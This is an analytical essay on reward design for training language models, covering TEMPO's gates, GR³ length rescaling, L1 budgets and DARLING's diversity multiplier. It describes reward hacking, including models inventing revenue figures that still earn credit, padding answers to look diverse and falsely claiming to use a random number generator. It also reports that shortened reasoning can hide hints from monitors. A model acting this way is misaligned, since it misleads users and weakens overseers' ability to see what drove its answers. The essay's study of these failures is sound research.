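### The energy-stock case

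In one example from the TEMPO paper, the gates favour the less accurate of two real answers. The task was to rank five energy companies by their return over the six months from 1 December 2019, a period that included the start of the pandemic. The TEMPO-trained model put the eventual worst performer second and scored 0.55. TimeSPEC, which removes leaked claims by checking them with searches, swapped the top two companies and also the third and fourth, and scored 0.90. Neither answer had any flagged leaks.

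Zhang and Stadie report the scores and coverage. Counting the words in the printed answers and applying the training formula gives the rest:

| | TEMPO | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Items cited | 10 of 10 | 6 of 14 |
| Words of reasoning | 88 | 135 |
| Coverage gate | 1 | 0.43 |
| Evidence gate | 1 | 1 |
| Reasoning gate | 0.73 | 1 |
| Gated reward | 0.40 | 0.39 |

TEMPO's answer gets a slightly higher reward than TimeSPEC's. Counting bracketed citation numbers as words, it has 98 words and a reward of 0.45. The paper calls the printed passages excerpts, so the full paragraphs may be longer. Extra length could only increase TEMPO's lead, because TimeSPEC's reasoning gate is already at 1.

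TimeSPEC's answer was not part of TEMPO's training, so this reversal did not affect the model. The same reversal in a training group could do harm despite the narrow margin, because GRPO magnifies small differences.

TimeSPEC's answer loses because it lists eight items that it never cites. Omitting them, without changing a word of the ranking or reasoning, would have raised the product of its coverage and evidence gates from 6/14 to 6/8 and its reward from 0.39 to 0.68.

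TEMPO's answer gives two facts about each company and explains how they affect the ranking. TimeSPEC's answer includes an admission that it has no direct evidence about the finances of three of the five companies, so its nearly correct order for those three is partly luck. A reader who wants to follow the reasoning could reasonably prefer TEMPO's answer, even though it is somewhat less accurate, but only if its supporting facts are true.

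### Ten items and two templates

Half of TEMPO's ten items give a company's revenue for the third quarter of 2019 and its change from a year earlier, which are easy to check. Targa Resources (2019), Chevron (2019) and Halliburton (2019) announced lower revenue than in the same quarter of 2018, while the quarterly filings of Marathon Petroleum and Occidental Petroleum show higher sales. The table compares the companies' figures with those in TEMPO's answer and in the answer from the model without TEMPO training. For three companies, the paper prints only the untrained model's growth rate.

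| Company | TEMPO's answer | Untrained model's answer | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon Petroleum | $25.8bn, up 12% | $23.1bn, up 12% | $31.0bn, up 35% |
| Targa Resources | $1.2bn, up 5% | $1.8bn, up 15% | $1.9bn, down 36% |
| Chevron | $32.5bn, up 7% | up 10% | $35bn, down 17% |
| Halliburton | $5.1bn, down 3% | down 11% | $5.6bn, down 10% |
| Occidental Petroleum | $8.9bn, up 10% | down 14% | $5.7bn, up 9% |

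All five of TEMPO's revenue figures are wrong, by 7% to more than 50%. It reports growth for two companies whose revenue fell, and only its growth rate for Occidental is close, but every item earns full credit.

The dates in TEMPO's answer are much more accurate than the figures. The announcement dates for Targa and Chevron are correct, and the one for Halliburton is ten days late but still before the cutoff. All three satisfy the checker, which tests for implausibly early dates. The prompt forbids invented numbers and tells the model to describe a fact in words if it is unsure of a figure, but no part of the reward enforces either instruction.

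The gates would count "Chevron is a large oil company", a true revenue figure and a false one equally, so they don't favour invention over honesty as such. But a model that knows fewer than eight useful facts gains by adding something, true or not. The untrained model's figures are also mostly wrong, so TEMPO training did not create the habit of inventing them, though it gave the model no direct reason to stop.

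Relevance doesn't affect the count either. Targa Resources attributed most of its fall in commodity sales to lower prices, and its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating earnings, was almost unchanged from a year earlier. So even the correct revenue figure would have been a poor guide to how the business was doing.

Zhang and Stadie call the second gate an evidence diversity gate, but it counts items. The training code removes duplicates only when their text is identical apart from capitalization. In the energy case, one sentence pattern about revenue and another about share prices, each repeated for five companies, count as ten distinct items. The salary answer for Patty Mills lists that he was a guard for San Antonio in the 2020–21 season and, separately, that he was a key backup guard for San Antonio that season, and these count as two items. Untrained models also repeat themselves this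 way, so the examples show that the gate does not prevent the repetition, but not that it causes it.

Even counting citations may be less reliable than it looks. In the paper's legal example, Zhang and Stadie report that TEMPO's reasoning cites three of seven items, but five of the item numbers appear in the printed paragraph. Under the training formula, five citations would earn two-thirds more than three. The discrepancy may be a mistake in preparing the example, but if the scoring code miscounted in the same way during training, it would have distorted the rewards.

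### The case for simple targets

Zhang and Stadie can defend their targets on practical grounds, because even a crude count can stop answers from shrinking, as happened under the third version of the reward. The targets also limit the damage from gaming, because a fully cited list earns no more with 30 items than with eight. In the final runs, the number of items stayed close to the untrained models' range, so there is no sign of runaway padding.

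The aim was to penalise only decline, but a target near the untrained median also rewards extra items from the first training step. Ties in accuracy make this worse. The stock score moves in steps of 0.05, and several completions may well give the same ranking. If all 12 give the same ranking, with full citation and enough reasoning, but six list eight items and six list seven, the whole update for that prompt trains the model to list one more item.

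A target nearer the bottom of the usual range, like the one already used for reasoning, would fit the stated aim better. A target of six would still have penalized the collapse to 3–5 items. A fully cited answer with four items would lose a third of its reward, while the difference between seven items and eight would not affect the reward.

It is also unclear how much harm the shorter answers did. Zhang and Stadie treat them as a loss of quality but do not report whether the forecasts became less accurate. Even if accuracy did not suffer, there is good reason to want longer lists, because TEMPO measures leakage only in the listed evidence and an answer with three items gives the checker little to examine. Requiring more items makes the check more informative if the prediction was based on them, but a model could also satisfy the gate by adding eight safe facts afterwards, which would not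 improve the check. Removing or altering a cited fact and seeing whether the prediction changes would help show whether the model relied on it.

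## GR³: a length factor that shrinks the reward of long answers

TEMPO penalises reasoning of fewer than 120 words, but developers more often have trouble with output that is too long. Reinforcement learning tends to make language models wordier without making them much better, which Li and colleagues call length inflation. When a checker marks answers right or wrong, a model can gain a little accuracy by reasoning for much longer. When a second model, the reward model, scores answers for quality, it may give long ones higher scores just for their length. In one experiment, ordinary GRPO training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's chat answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

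Li and colleagues' remedy is Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. It multiplies the task reward R by a length factor

S = 1 / (1 + α × ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ is the completion's length in tokens, ℓ̄ is the mean length in its group and α sets the strength. For mathematics and code, α is 0.33. A completion of half the mean length then keeps 86% of its task reward, one of mean length keeps 75% and one of double the mean length keeps 60%.

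Unlike TEMPO's gates, this factor has neither a floor nor a target. It approaches 1 only as the length approaches zero, so a shorter answer always earns more than an equally good longer one. The factor depends on an answer's length relative to the policy's answers to the same prompt. Hard problems therefore allow longer answers, because the policy's answers to them are longer. But if every answer to a prompt shrinks by half, the factors stay the same and the pressure to shorten answers continues.

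Doubling an answer's length from the mean cuts the factor by a fifth, so the longer answer needs a task reward about 25% higher to come out ahead. With a continuous reward, an answer that scores 0.80 at double the mean length receives 0.48, less than the 0.49 for an answer that scores 0.65 at mean length. With a binary reward, the factor cannot reverse the order of two answers in this way, because a wrong answer receives 0 at any length.

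For chat, where the reward is continuous, the hyperparameter table lists a far smaller α of 0.00133. The factor is then 0.9987 at mean length and 0.9973 at double, so the answer that scores 0.80 easily gets the higher reward. Even a factor this weak can still matter when the task rewards are close together. The chat reward is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, of the answer's reward-model score minus a reference answer's. Once a policy's answers are far better than the reference, their rewards are all just below 1. A lead of 6 points gives 0.9975 and a lead of 7 gives 0.9991. That gap is about as small as the length factor's effect, and GRPO magnifies small gaps.

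This would also explain why answers in the chat runs first got longer and later got shorter again. Li and colleagues describe the pattern as securing quality first and trimming afterwards.

### Where length enters the advantage

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so the signal from length depends on what is left after that subtraction. Write μ_R and μ_S for the group means of R and S. For a weighted sum, the result is

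(R + λS) − mean = (R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)

The length term has the same weight λ in a right answer and a wrong one, so brevity pays either way.

For a product, the first step is to split S into its mean and its deviation from the mean:

RS = μ_S R + R(S − μ_S)

The mean of RS is μ_R μ_S + c, where c is the covariance of R and S within the group. Subtracting that mean gives

RS − mean = μ_S(R − μ_R) + R(S − μ_S) − c

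The first term depends on the task reward, and the last is the same for every completion. The middle one is the length term, weighted by R instead of λ, so it vanishes for a wrong answer with R = 0 and has full weight for a right answer with R = 1.

Li and colleagues conclude that length pressure is weak when rewards are low and strengthens as the model improves. With graded rewards, this is true only of the size of the reward differences within a group. If every completion for a hard prompt has a task reward of 0.1, that common factor cancels, and training favours the shortest answer as strongly as if every completion had scored 0.9. The length term has no effect only when the task reward is exactly zero.

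In Li and colleagues' comparison, though, the product did better than a sum. When they trained with an additive length penalty, at each of several weights λ, the answers quickly got shorter but the task reward fell. With the product, the task reward kept improving.

With binary rewards, a product is the same thing as a penalty that applies only to correct answers. Such a penalty can be written as

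R + (S − 1) if R = 1, and R otherwise

A correct answer earns 1 + (S − 1) = S and a wrong one earns 0, the same as under R × S. Several earlier methods had this form, and TAG, another reward design, makes brevity rewards conditional in a similar way. Multiplying therefore offers something new only when the task reward is graded.

Li and colleagues extended the conditional penalty to chat by applying it only to answers whose task reward exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tried gave a lower task reward than plain GRPO, and answers became shorter than the untrained model's. They attribute this to the discontinuity at the threshold. An answer that rises just above the threshold incurs a penalty of 1 − S, so a small improvement in quality can lower the total reward. A bonus for short answers above the threshold would avoid this problem, but they tested only a penalty.

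### How to choose α

To find a value of α that does not discourage good answers for being long, Li and colleagues consider a hypothetical answer that has the highest task reward in its group, R_max, and exactly the mean length. They require that

R_max / (1 + α) ≥ the group's mean reward after rescaling

so that this typical best answer does not get a negative advantage. They measure how often the condition holds in a short run at the start of GRPO training, and pick the largest α for which it holds consistently, for example in at least 99.9% of cases.

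Suppose 15 of 16 answers are right and each is 0.8 times the mean length, while the wrong one is four times the mean length. At α = 0.33, a right answer of mean length would get a reward of 0.752, just above the group's mean reward of 0.742. At α = 1, it would get 0.500, below the mean reward of 0.521, so training would discourage it.

The condition protects a typical correct answer, but not every correct answer. If most correct answers are close to the mean length and α is 0.33, a longer correct answer keeps a positive advantage up to about 5 times the mean length when 8 of 16 answers are right. The limit falls to 2.3 times when 12 are right and 1.27 times when 15 are, because more correct answers raise the group's mean reward.

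Li and colleagues argue that at high success rates no α, however small, can keep every correct answer's advantage positive. Strictly, that holds only when all the answers are correct. If one answer in 16 is wrong, the mean reward is about a sixteenth below the average reward for a correct answer, so a correct answer with a small enough length penalty still scores above the mean. At α = 0.05, correct answers up to 2.4 times the mean length would still have a positive advantage.

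When all the answers are right but their lengths differ, the conflict is unavoidable, because advantages sum to zero and some correct answers must have negative ones. Even an answer of mean length gets a below-average factor. For example, if half the answers are half the mean length and the other half are 1.5 times the mean, the average factor at α = 0.33 is 0.764, whereas an answer of mean length gets 0.752. The curve of S is steeper at short lengths, so short answers raise the average more than long ones lower it. By Jensen's inequality, this holds for any positive α.

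GRPO would also give full weight to a group in which every answer has the maximum reward, however small α was. Li and colleagues therefore filter out these groups, which loses no information about correctness.

### Mathematics, code and chat

The main mathematics experiment started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, an open reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the mean number of tokens in brackets. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mostly easier problems. Laser and DLER are methods that mainly aim to shorten reasoning.

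| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 (13,213) | 39.4 (14,032) | 89.8 (6,385) | 92.1 (3,994) |
| GRPO | 57.1 (11,079) | 44.7 (12,540) | 90.3 (7,256) | 92.1 (5,006) |
| GR³ | 60.1 (7,923) | 46.9 (8,582) | 93.0 (3,090) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| Laser | 51.7 (4,931) | 36.7 (5,048) | 88.1 (2,427) | 92.4 (1,580) |
| DLER | 49.5 (3,272) | 35.6 (3,288) | 91.4 (2,255) | 93.2 (1,650) |

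GR³ beat GRPO on all four tests with 28% to 65% fewer tokens. It also beat DLER by a wide margin on AIME, but on MATH500 DLER came within a point and used slightly fewer tokens. The comparison with GRPO is fairer, because Laser and DLER are published models that other teams trained in their own ways. A short limit on output during training may by itself shorten a model's answers, whatever the reward (*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, 2026), but GR³ and GRPO trained with the same limit of 16,384 tokens.

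Surprisingly, the length penalty also improves accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO spreads its signal over many tokens that contribute little, while shorter answers concentrate it on the steps that matter. Their sample outputs suggest a simpler explanation for some of the gain, which is that a model that reliably finishes its answers scores better even if it reasons no better. One question asked which way a skater who starts facing north will face after spinning 2,250 degrees to the right. A GRPO-trained model of 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly worked out the remainder of 90 degrees and reached east, but never gave a final answer. The GR³-trained model worked it out once, checked it and answered.

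On code, the main benefit of GR³ was shorter answers. The 7B model scored 41.6 on LiveCodeBench with 7,504 tokens after GR³ training, and 42.4 with 10,956 tokens after GRPO. On MultiPL-E, which tests programming in several languages, the scores were 70.9 after GR³ and 71.1 after GRPO, but the GR³ model used fewer than half as many tokens.

The chat experiments show most clearly why length needs controlling. Arena-Hard-Auto compares answers without correcting for their length, whereas the AlpacaEval score includes a correction.

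| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

GRPO raised the smaller model's score by 19 points on the first test and lowered it by 6 on the second. Much of the apparent improvement probably came from writing longer answers. GR³ improved both scores and made answers little or no longer.

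A sweep of α on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model shows how much the strength matters:

| α | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 (16,531) | 83.9 (5,399) |
| GRPO, no length factor | 39.6 (13,054) | 85.6 (7,138) |
| 0.10 | 43.2 (10,759) | 88.2 (3,419) |
| 0.20 | 45.1 (10,174) | 88.9 (2,838) |
| 0.33 | 45.2 (8,381) | 89.3 (2,214) |
| 0.50 | 40.5 (7,923) | 87.1 (1,705) |
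| 1.00 | 34.9 (6,316) | 83.0 (848) |

The calibrated value, α = 0.33, gave the best score on both tests, although 0.20 was nearly as accurate. Raising α from 0.33 to 0.50 lowered the AIME score by almost 5 points and shortened answers by only about 460 tokens. At α = 1, the MATH500 score was slightly lower than before training. A multiplicative length factor can still over-compress answers if it is too strong.

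### Budgets, discounts and trigger words

GR³ measures length against the rest of the group. A year earlier, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, had measured it against a budget stated in the prompt. Their L1-Max reward is

R × clip(α(n_budget − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, n is the completion's length in tokens, and clip keeps the factor between 0 and 1. The offset of 0.5 means that a correct answer exactly on budget earns half the full reward. Without it, the factor would already be zero at the budget, and a correct answer that ran slightly over would earn no more than a wrong one.

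The paper gives α = 0.0003 for an earlier stage of training. If L1-Max used the same value, the factor would reach 1 at 1,667 tokens under budget and 0 at 1,667 over. Shortening an answer beyond 1,667 tokens under budget would therefore not raise the factor further. With a budget below 1,667 tokens, even an empty answer would get a factor below 1. At a budget of 512 tokens, the highest possible factor would be 0.65.

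A gradual penalty lets correct answers of different lengths earn different rewards. Aggarwal and Welleck write that it is also necessary for the gradient to propagate in GRPO, but a hard cut-off would work too, since GRPO never differentiates the reward.

The earlier stage, L1-Exact, used a sum, R − 0.0003 × |n_target − n|, to teach the model to hit a stated length. A correct answer more than 3,333 tokens off target then earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. After 700 steps of L1-Exact and 120 of L1-Max, the 1.5-billion-parameter model matched a version trained without length control but with the same 4,000-token limit. It often used only half as many tokens as L1-Exact, whose accuracy was about 1% lower. This does not show that products work better than sums, because L1-Max trained for longer and only had to stay under a given length, while L1-Exact had to match it.

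The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) later applied the recipe to a larger model. This Korean reasoning model trained for about 300 steps on L1-Exact and then about 100 on L1-Max, with budgets of up to 16,384 tokens.

Another option is to multiply the reward by γ^K, where γ is slightly less than 1 and K is the number of reasoning tokens. *Learning When to Think* (2026) points out that this ties the size of the advantages to absolute length. With γ = 0.9999, for example, a 2,000-token answer earns 90% as much as a 1,000-token one, but a 20,000-token answer earns only 37% as much as a 10,000-token one. GR³ treats a doubling of length the same way at any scale, whereas γ^K penalizes it most on hard problems, where long reasoning is most likely to be necessary.

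The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a factor for correct answers that is based on words such as "wait" and "hmm", which tend to mark second thoughts, rather than on length. The factor shrinks as the number of these words grows. Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained 0.6 of them on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Their frequency per 1,000 characters also fell, from 0.75 to 0.21, so shorter answers don't fully explain the drop. But a model could avoid the penalty by expressing second thoughts in other words.

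### A penalty that divides by the spread of lengths

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, also multiply correctness by a length factor:

R × (1 − α × sigmoid((ℓ − m) / s))

The mean m and standard deviation s come from the lengths of the correct answers to the same prompt. With α below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Li and colleagues tested this penalty on the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, along with fixed cut-offs that mark an answer wrong if it has not finished in time. These are the results after 800 steps:

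| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 (12,885) | 87.2 (5,788) |
| Cut-off at about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 (3,419) | 86.5 (1,438) |
| Cut-off at about 8,000 tokens | 34.8 (6,684) | 87.6 (2,918) |
| Spread-based penalty, α = 0.01 | 41.4 (9,544) | 76.0 (1,349) |
| Spread-based penalty, α = 0.2 | 41.3 (10,412) | 60.5 (1,265) |
| GR³ | 44.0 (8,760) | 88.7 (2,405) |

The cut-offs hurt performance on the hard problems, and the spread-based penalty hurt it on the easier ones. In one example, the model had to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single line of garbled algebra and answered −2i, but the correct answer is −2 + 7i.

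Li and colleagues classify this penalty as additive because the resulting reward can be written as R minus a term that applies only when R is 1. That reward is also a product under their own equivalence for binary rewards, so the choice between adding and multiplying cannot explain why this penalty scored 60.5 on MATH500 when GR³ scored 88.7.

They attribute this to the division by s. On an easy problem, a confident model writes answers of nearly equal length, so s is tiny and a small difference in length counts as a large deviation. Suppose correct answers average 500 tokens with a standard deviation s of 5. At α = 0.2, ten extra tokens lower the reward from 0.90 to 0.82. If s were 100, they would lower it by only 0.005. GR³ divides by the mean length, which does not shrink toward zero as answers become similar in length, so its factor falls by 0.004 in both cases.

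The second division by a spread is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which Arora and Zanette had warned about. Their own method only subtracts a baseline from the reward. Suppose all the answers to a prompt are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so after the division the shortest answer has an advantage of √3, whatever the value of α. When Arora and Zanette added this division in an experiment, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

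Li and colleagues used the standard GRPO advantage, so they apparently combined the penalty with the step that its designers had rejected. Consistent with this, a twentyfold difference in α hardly changed answer length on MATH500 (1,349 and 1,265 tokens). In the original experiments, α did control the trade-off between length and accuracy. With α = 0.1, the 7B model's answers on MATH500 became 30% shorter and its accuracy fell by 1%, though after only about 100 training steps.

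GR³ would have the same weakness in all-correct groups if it did not filter them out, so some of its 28-point lead may come from the filter rather than the formula. Running both length factors with and without the filter would show how much of the lead the filter explains.

### Collapse among correct answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested how stable such rewards are by training Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps under 11 reward designs. One was R × (1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/L)), where L is the maximum length, so that only correct answers earn a bonus for brevity. Of two runs with different random seeds, one ended at 84.4% on MATH500 with 2,255 tokens, compared with 88.8% and 5,553 tokens before training. The other collapsed to 59.6% and 591 tokens, so a multiplicative reward can fail even with the bonus restricted to correct answers.

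Lee and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to length penalties for wrong answers. All the designs with a continuous penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of only 0.01. The evidence from the smallest weights is weaker than it looks, because the run at 0.01 followed almost the same path as the run with no penalty on wrong answers, which also collapsed. Both had fallen to about 2,800 tokens by step 400. The formula printed for these runs also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the reverse of what the accompanying theory assumes.

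The proposed remedy, ACOER, bases the length budget for correct answers on a moving average of recent lengths and does not let it fall below a minimum. It also eases the pressure to shorten answers when accuracy drops. It ended at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens. GR³ also follows the current average but has neither safeguard. Its runs of up to 1,000 steps did not collapse, but a single run can easily miss a failure that depends on the random seed.

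### An outside test with graded rewards

The main argument for GR³ over a conditional penalty is that GR³ works with graded rewards. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how often GR³ changes the sign of an advantage. They applied it with the same α to the same stored groups of answers, using graded quality scores and four versions of those scores reduced to 0 or 1. The sign changed in 11.73% of cases with graded scores and 0.30% with binary ones.

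Advantages change sign easily because graded scores within a group are often close. If an answer scores only slightly above average and others in the group are shorter, the length factor can lower its reward below the group average, even if its own length is normal. Li and colleagues' calibration does not prevent this, because it protects only the typical answer with the group's highest reward.

Weng and colleagues' alternative, QGLAS, first computes the advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage answer. Because the bonus only increases advantages that are already positive, no advantage changes sign. The bonus is larger when the good answers are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better.

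They trained two models for 1,000 steps and compared average scores on instruction following, difficult chat prompts and creative writing:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 (3,792) | 43.0 (6,571) |
| Quality only | 32.0 (4,207) | 60.3 (7,199) |
| GR³ | 29.2 (2,824) | 55.1 (4,780) |
| QGLAS | 32.3 (2,845) | 60.0 (4,904) |

With about a third fewer tokens, GR³ kept 76% and 70% of the improvement from quality-only training, while QGLAS kept 102% and 98%. For GLM-4.7-Flash, GR³ lost the most on the difficult chat prompts, where it scored 50.0, compared with 60.2 for quality-only training.

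This conflicts with Li and colleagues' chat results, in which GR³ lost no quality. The difference may partly be because Li and colleagues chose α to protect good answers, whereas Weng and colleagues chose it to match the other methods' compression. But Weng and colleagues also tried a range of α values on Qwen3-4B, and every one lost some quality. They were testing a rival to their own method, with different prompts and a different training algorithm, so the size of the gap may not carry over. The sign changes follow from the arithmetic, and they give good reason to doubt that a length factor inside the reward is harmless when scores are close.

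### Shorter reasoning and oversight

Written reasoning also helps people and monitoring systems see what influenced an answer, and a model under pressure to be brief might leave those influences out. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models with L1-Exact, a fixed cut-off and a length bonus relative to the group. None of these methods is GR³, and two of them add or subtract a length term instead of multiplying the reward by a length factor, but they put similar pressure on length.

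The first measure was how much a model's reasoning on one question helps other models predict its answer to a similar question. It fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, not because their reasoning left things out. Inconsistent answers make any explanation a poorer guide to what a model will do next. With the group-relative bonus, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65% shorter but slightly more useful for prediction, so length alone did not determine the result.

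The second measure was whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell that a hint changed the answer. When the hint revealed the user's own views, the monitor did almost as well after training as before, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. In the medical questions, the hint was instead a sentence such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Under the tightest budget, 512 tokens, the monitor's score on these questions fell from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B and by more than 0.2 for the other two models.

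Sometimes the shortened reasoning no longer mentioned the hint. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the hint in 40% of hinted answers, up from 6%. In other cases the reasoning still mentioned the hint, but as support for a medical argument instead of as the reason for the answer.

The loss depended more on how far training had compressed the reasoning than on its final length. Nobody has yet measured this for GR³, but if it behaves similarly, the calibrated setting is less of a concern than the strongest one. On MATH500, GR³ shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 59% at α = 0.33 and by 84% at α = 1.

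Rewarding longer reasoning does not reliably make it easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) compares training that rewards informative reasoning with training that rewards only length. On programming problems, the monitor caught about ten times as many cases after training for informativeness, even though the average reasoning length was the same. On safety tests, training for informativeness made the reasoning both shorter and easier to monitor, while the length reward brought no improvement. In another environment, the length reward produced long, repetitive descriptions of procedure.

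## DARLING and MoDA: multiplying quality by diversity

DARLING compares each completion's meaning with the rest of its group, much as GR³ compares length. The more a completion's content differs from the others, the more of its quality reward it keeps. Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced DARLING in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers alike.

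The cause is the objective, which averages reward over answers. An average can't exceed its largest member, so there is always an optimal policy that gives only one answer, as GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. If one story scores 0.81 and another 0.80, the optimal policy gives the first all the probability. If they tie, every mixture of the two is equally good, so nothing in the objective preserves both.

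Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on quality alone cut the number of different answers it gave per prompt on the NoveltyBench benchmark from 5.28 to 2.08. Before any such training, the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked four times for one online shop to try for a leather wallet, and it answered "Amazon" every time.

### Scoring a completion against its group

DARLING samples eight completions per prompt. A small trained classifier judges which of them mean the same, and the verdicts sort the group into clusters. The diversity score of completion i in a group of n is

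Dᵢ = (number of completions outside i's cluster) / (n − 1)

and its reward is rᵢ × Dᵢ, where rᵢ is the quality score. (TEMPO's "evidence diversity" is a different thing, a count of items inside one answer.) The published formula also passes D through a function that normalises it to between 0 and 1, without defining the function. Dividing by n − 1 already achieves this, and Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, use nothing more in their own version of DARLING.

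Suppose five completions answer one prompt. Three are good and say the same thing, one is good and unusual, and one is bad and unusual. DARLING computes each completion's advantage as its reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does.

| Completion | Quality | Diversity | Product | Advantage, quality alone | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, good (three) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
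| Unusual, good | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.12 | +0.36 |
| Unusual, bad | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.48 | −0.24 |

Training reinforces the unusual good answer three times as strongly as it would on quality alone. It still discourages the bad answer, but only half as strongly, and it now also slightly discourages the three ordinary good answers. Any unusual answer with a quality above 0.4 would outrank those ordinary good answers.

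The diversity score has no floor, so if all eight completions fall into one cluster, every reward is zero and the group provides no training signal, even if some answers are better than others. Without a floor, the classifier's mistakes also have a large effect on the rewards. If it wrongly separates one completion from seven equivalents, that completion gets a diversity score of 1 and the others get 1/7. On 100 held-out pairs, the classifier matched human judgements 78% of the time. A second classifier, for mathematics, compares solution methods and matched another language model's labels on 89% of its test pairs.

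### Multiplying compared with adding

Li and colleagues chose a product because quality and diversity scores have different scales, so one can dominate a plain sum. They also tested a sum after subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The table includes their other ablations on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two columns are percentage win rates, corrected for length on AlpacaEval. σ is the standard deviation in the advantage.

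| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard v2.0, creative writing | NoveltyBench, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| Quality alone, with σ | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality alone, without σ | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity, with σ | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity, without σ (DARLING) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |
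| Quality × word-level diversity, without σ | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |

The product beat the sum by 2 points on AlpacaEval and was about equal on the other two tests. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, the sum scored 32.7 and the product 31.1, which is within the margin of error. Without the length correction, the product's lead on AlpacaEval would be 4.5 points, but part of that larger lead came from longer answers.

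Li and colleagues prefer the product because it is simpler, with no rescaling and no mixing weight to tune. The sum they tested had no tuned weight either. They standardised the scores and added them, and this performed nearly as well as the product. In the group of five above, such a sum gives the ordinary answers −0.32, the unusual good one +1.72 and the unusual bad one −0.78, with the same signs and order as under the product.

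### How much of the gain comes from diversity

Dropping the division by σ explains a good part of DARLING's lead over ordinary GRPO. On AlpacaEval, DARLING leads by 6.4 points, and quality-only training gains 3.8 of those just by dropping the division. On creative writing, quality-only training without σ scores 68.1, close to DARLING's 68.8. The diversity factor clearly adds variety, raising the number of different answers from 2.28 to 5.49.

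Dividing by σ does harm here because a reward model's scores are continuous and noisy. When eight answers are about equally good, most of the spread that the division magnifies is noise. The 0-or-1 rewards for mathematics don't have this noise, and removing σ from quality-only training there changed the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base only from 23.4% to 23.5%.

For that reason, the mathematics results are better evidence that rewarding diversity can improve quality. DARLING raised the same model's accuracy to 26.9%. The model solved 61.0% of problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.4% after GRPO. Three of the four competitions have only 30 problems each, but the 14-billion-parameter model also improved on all four.

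The choice of diversity measure matters more than whether diversity is added to quality or multiplied by it. Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with the share of a completion's four-word sequences that appear in no other completion. Chat quality held up, but the number of different answers fell to 3.59. In mathematics, accuracy dropped to 22.5%, below plain GRPO. The model had found easy ways to produce unique word sequences. In one example, it solved a geometry problem and then added comments on which parts were tough, what it had learned and how it would rate the difficulty. In other cases it switched language. Multiplying by correctness did not prevent this, because it only stops wrong answers from earning the diversity reward.

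DARLING's classifier is harder to satisfy, but padding can still pass as diversity. The DARLING-trained 70-billion-parameter model answered the wallet question with Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. Each answer included a paragraph of reasons, although the prompt had asked for a single suggestion without the reasoning. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. When the prompt was to pick a number, the model gave 53 twice in four tries, and three of the answers included a claim to have used a cryptographic random number generator. The reward model may be partly responsible for the extra text, but adding new details is also an easy way to make answers look different.

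### The weight inside a product

A product has no explicit weights, but the range and zero point of each factor similarly determine its influence. The zero point also mattered for TEMPO's task reward, but here it is arbitrary. Reward models of this kind learn from which of two answers people prefer, so only the differences between their scores are meaningful.

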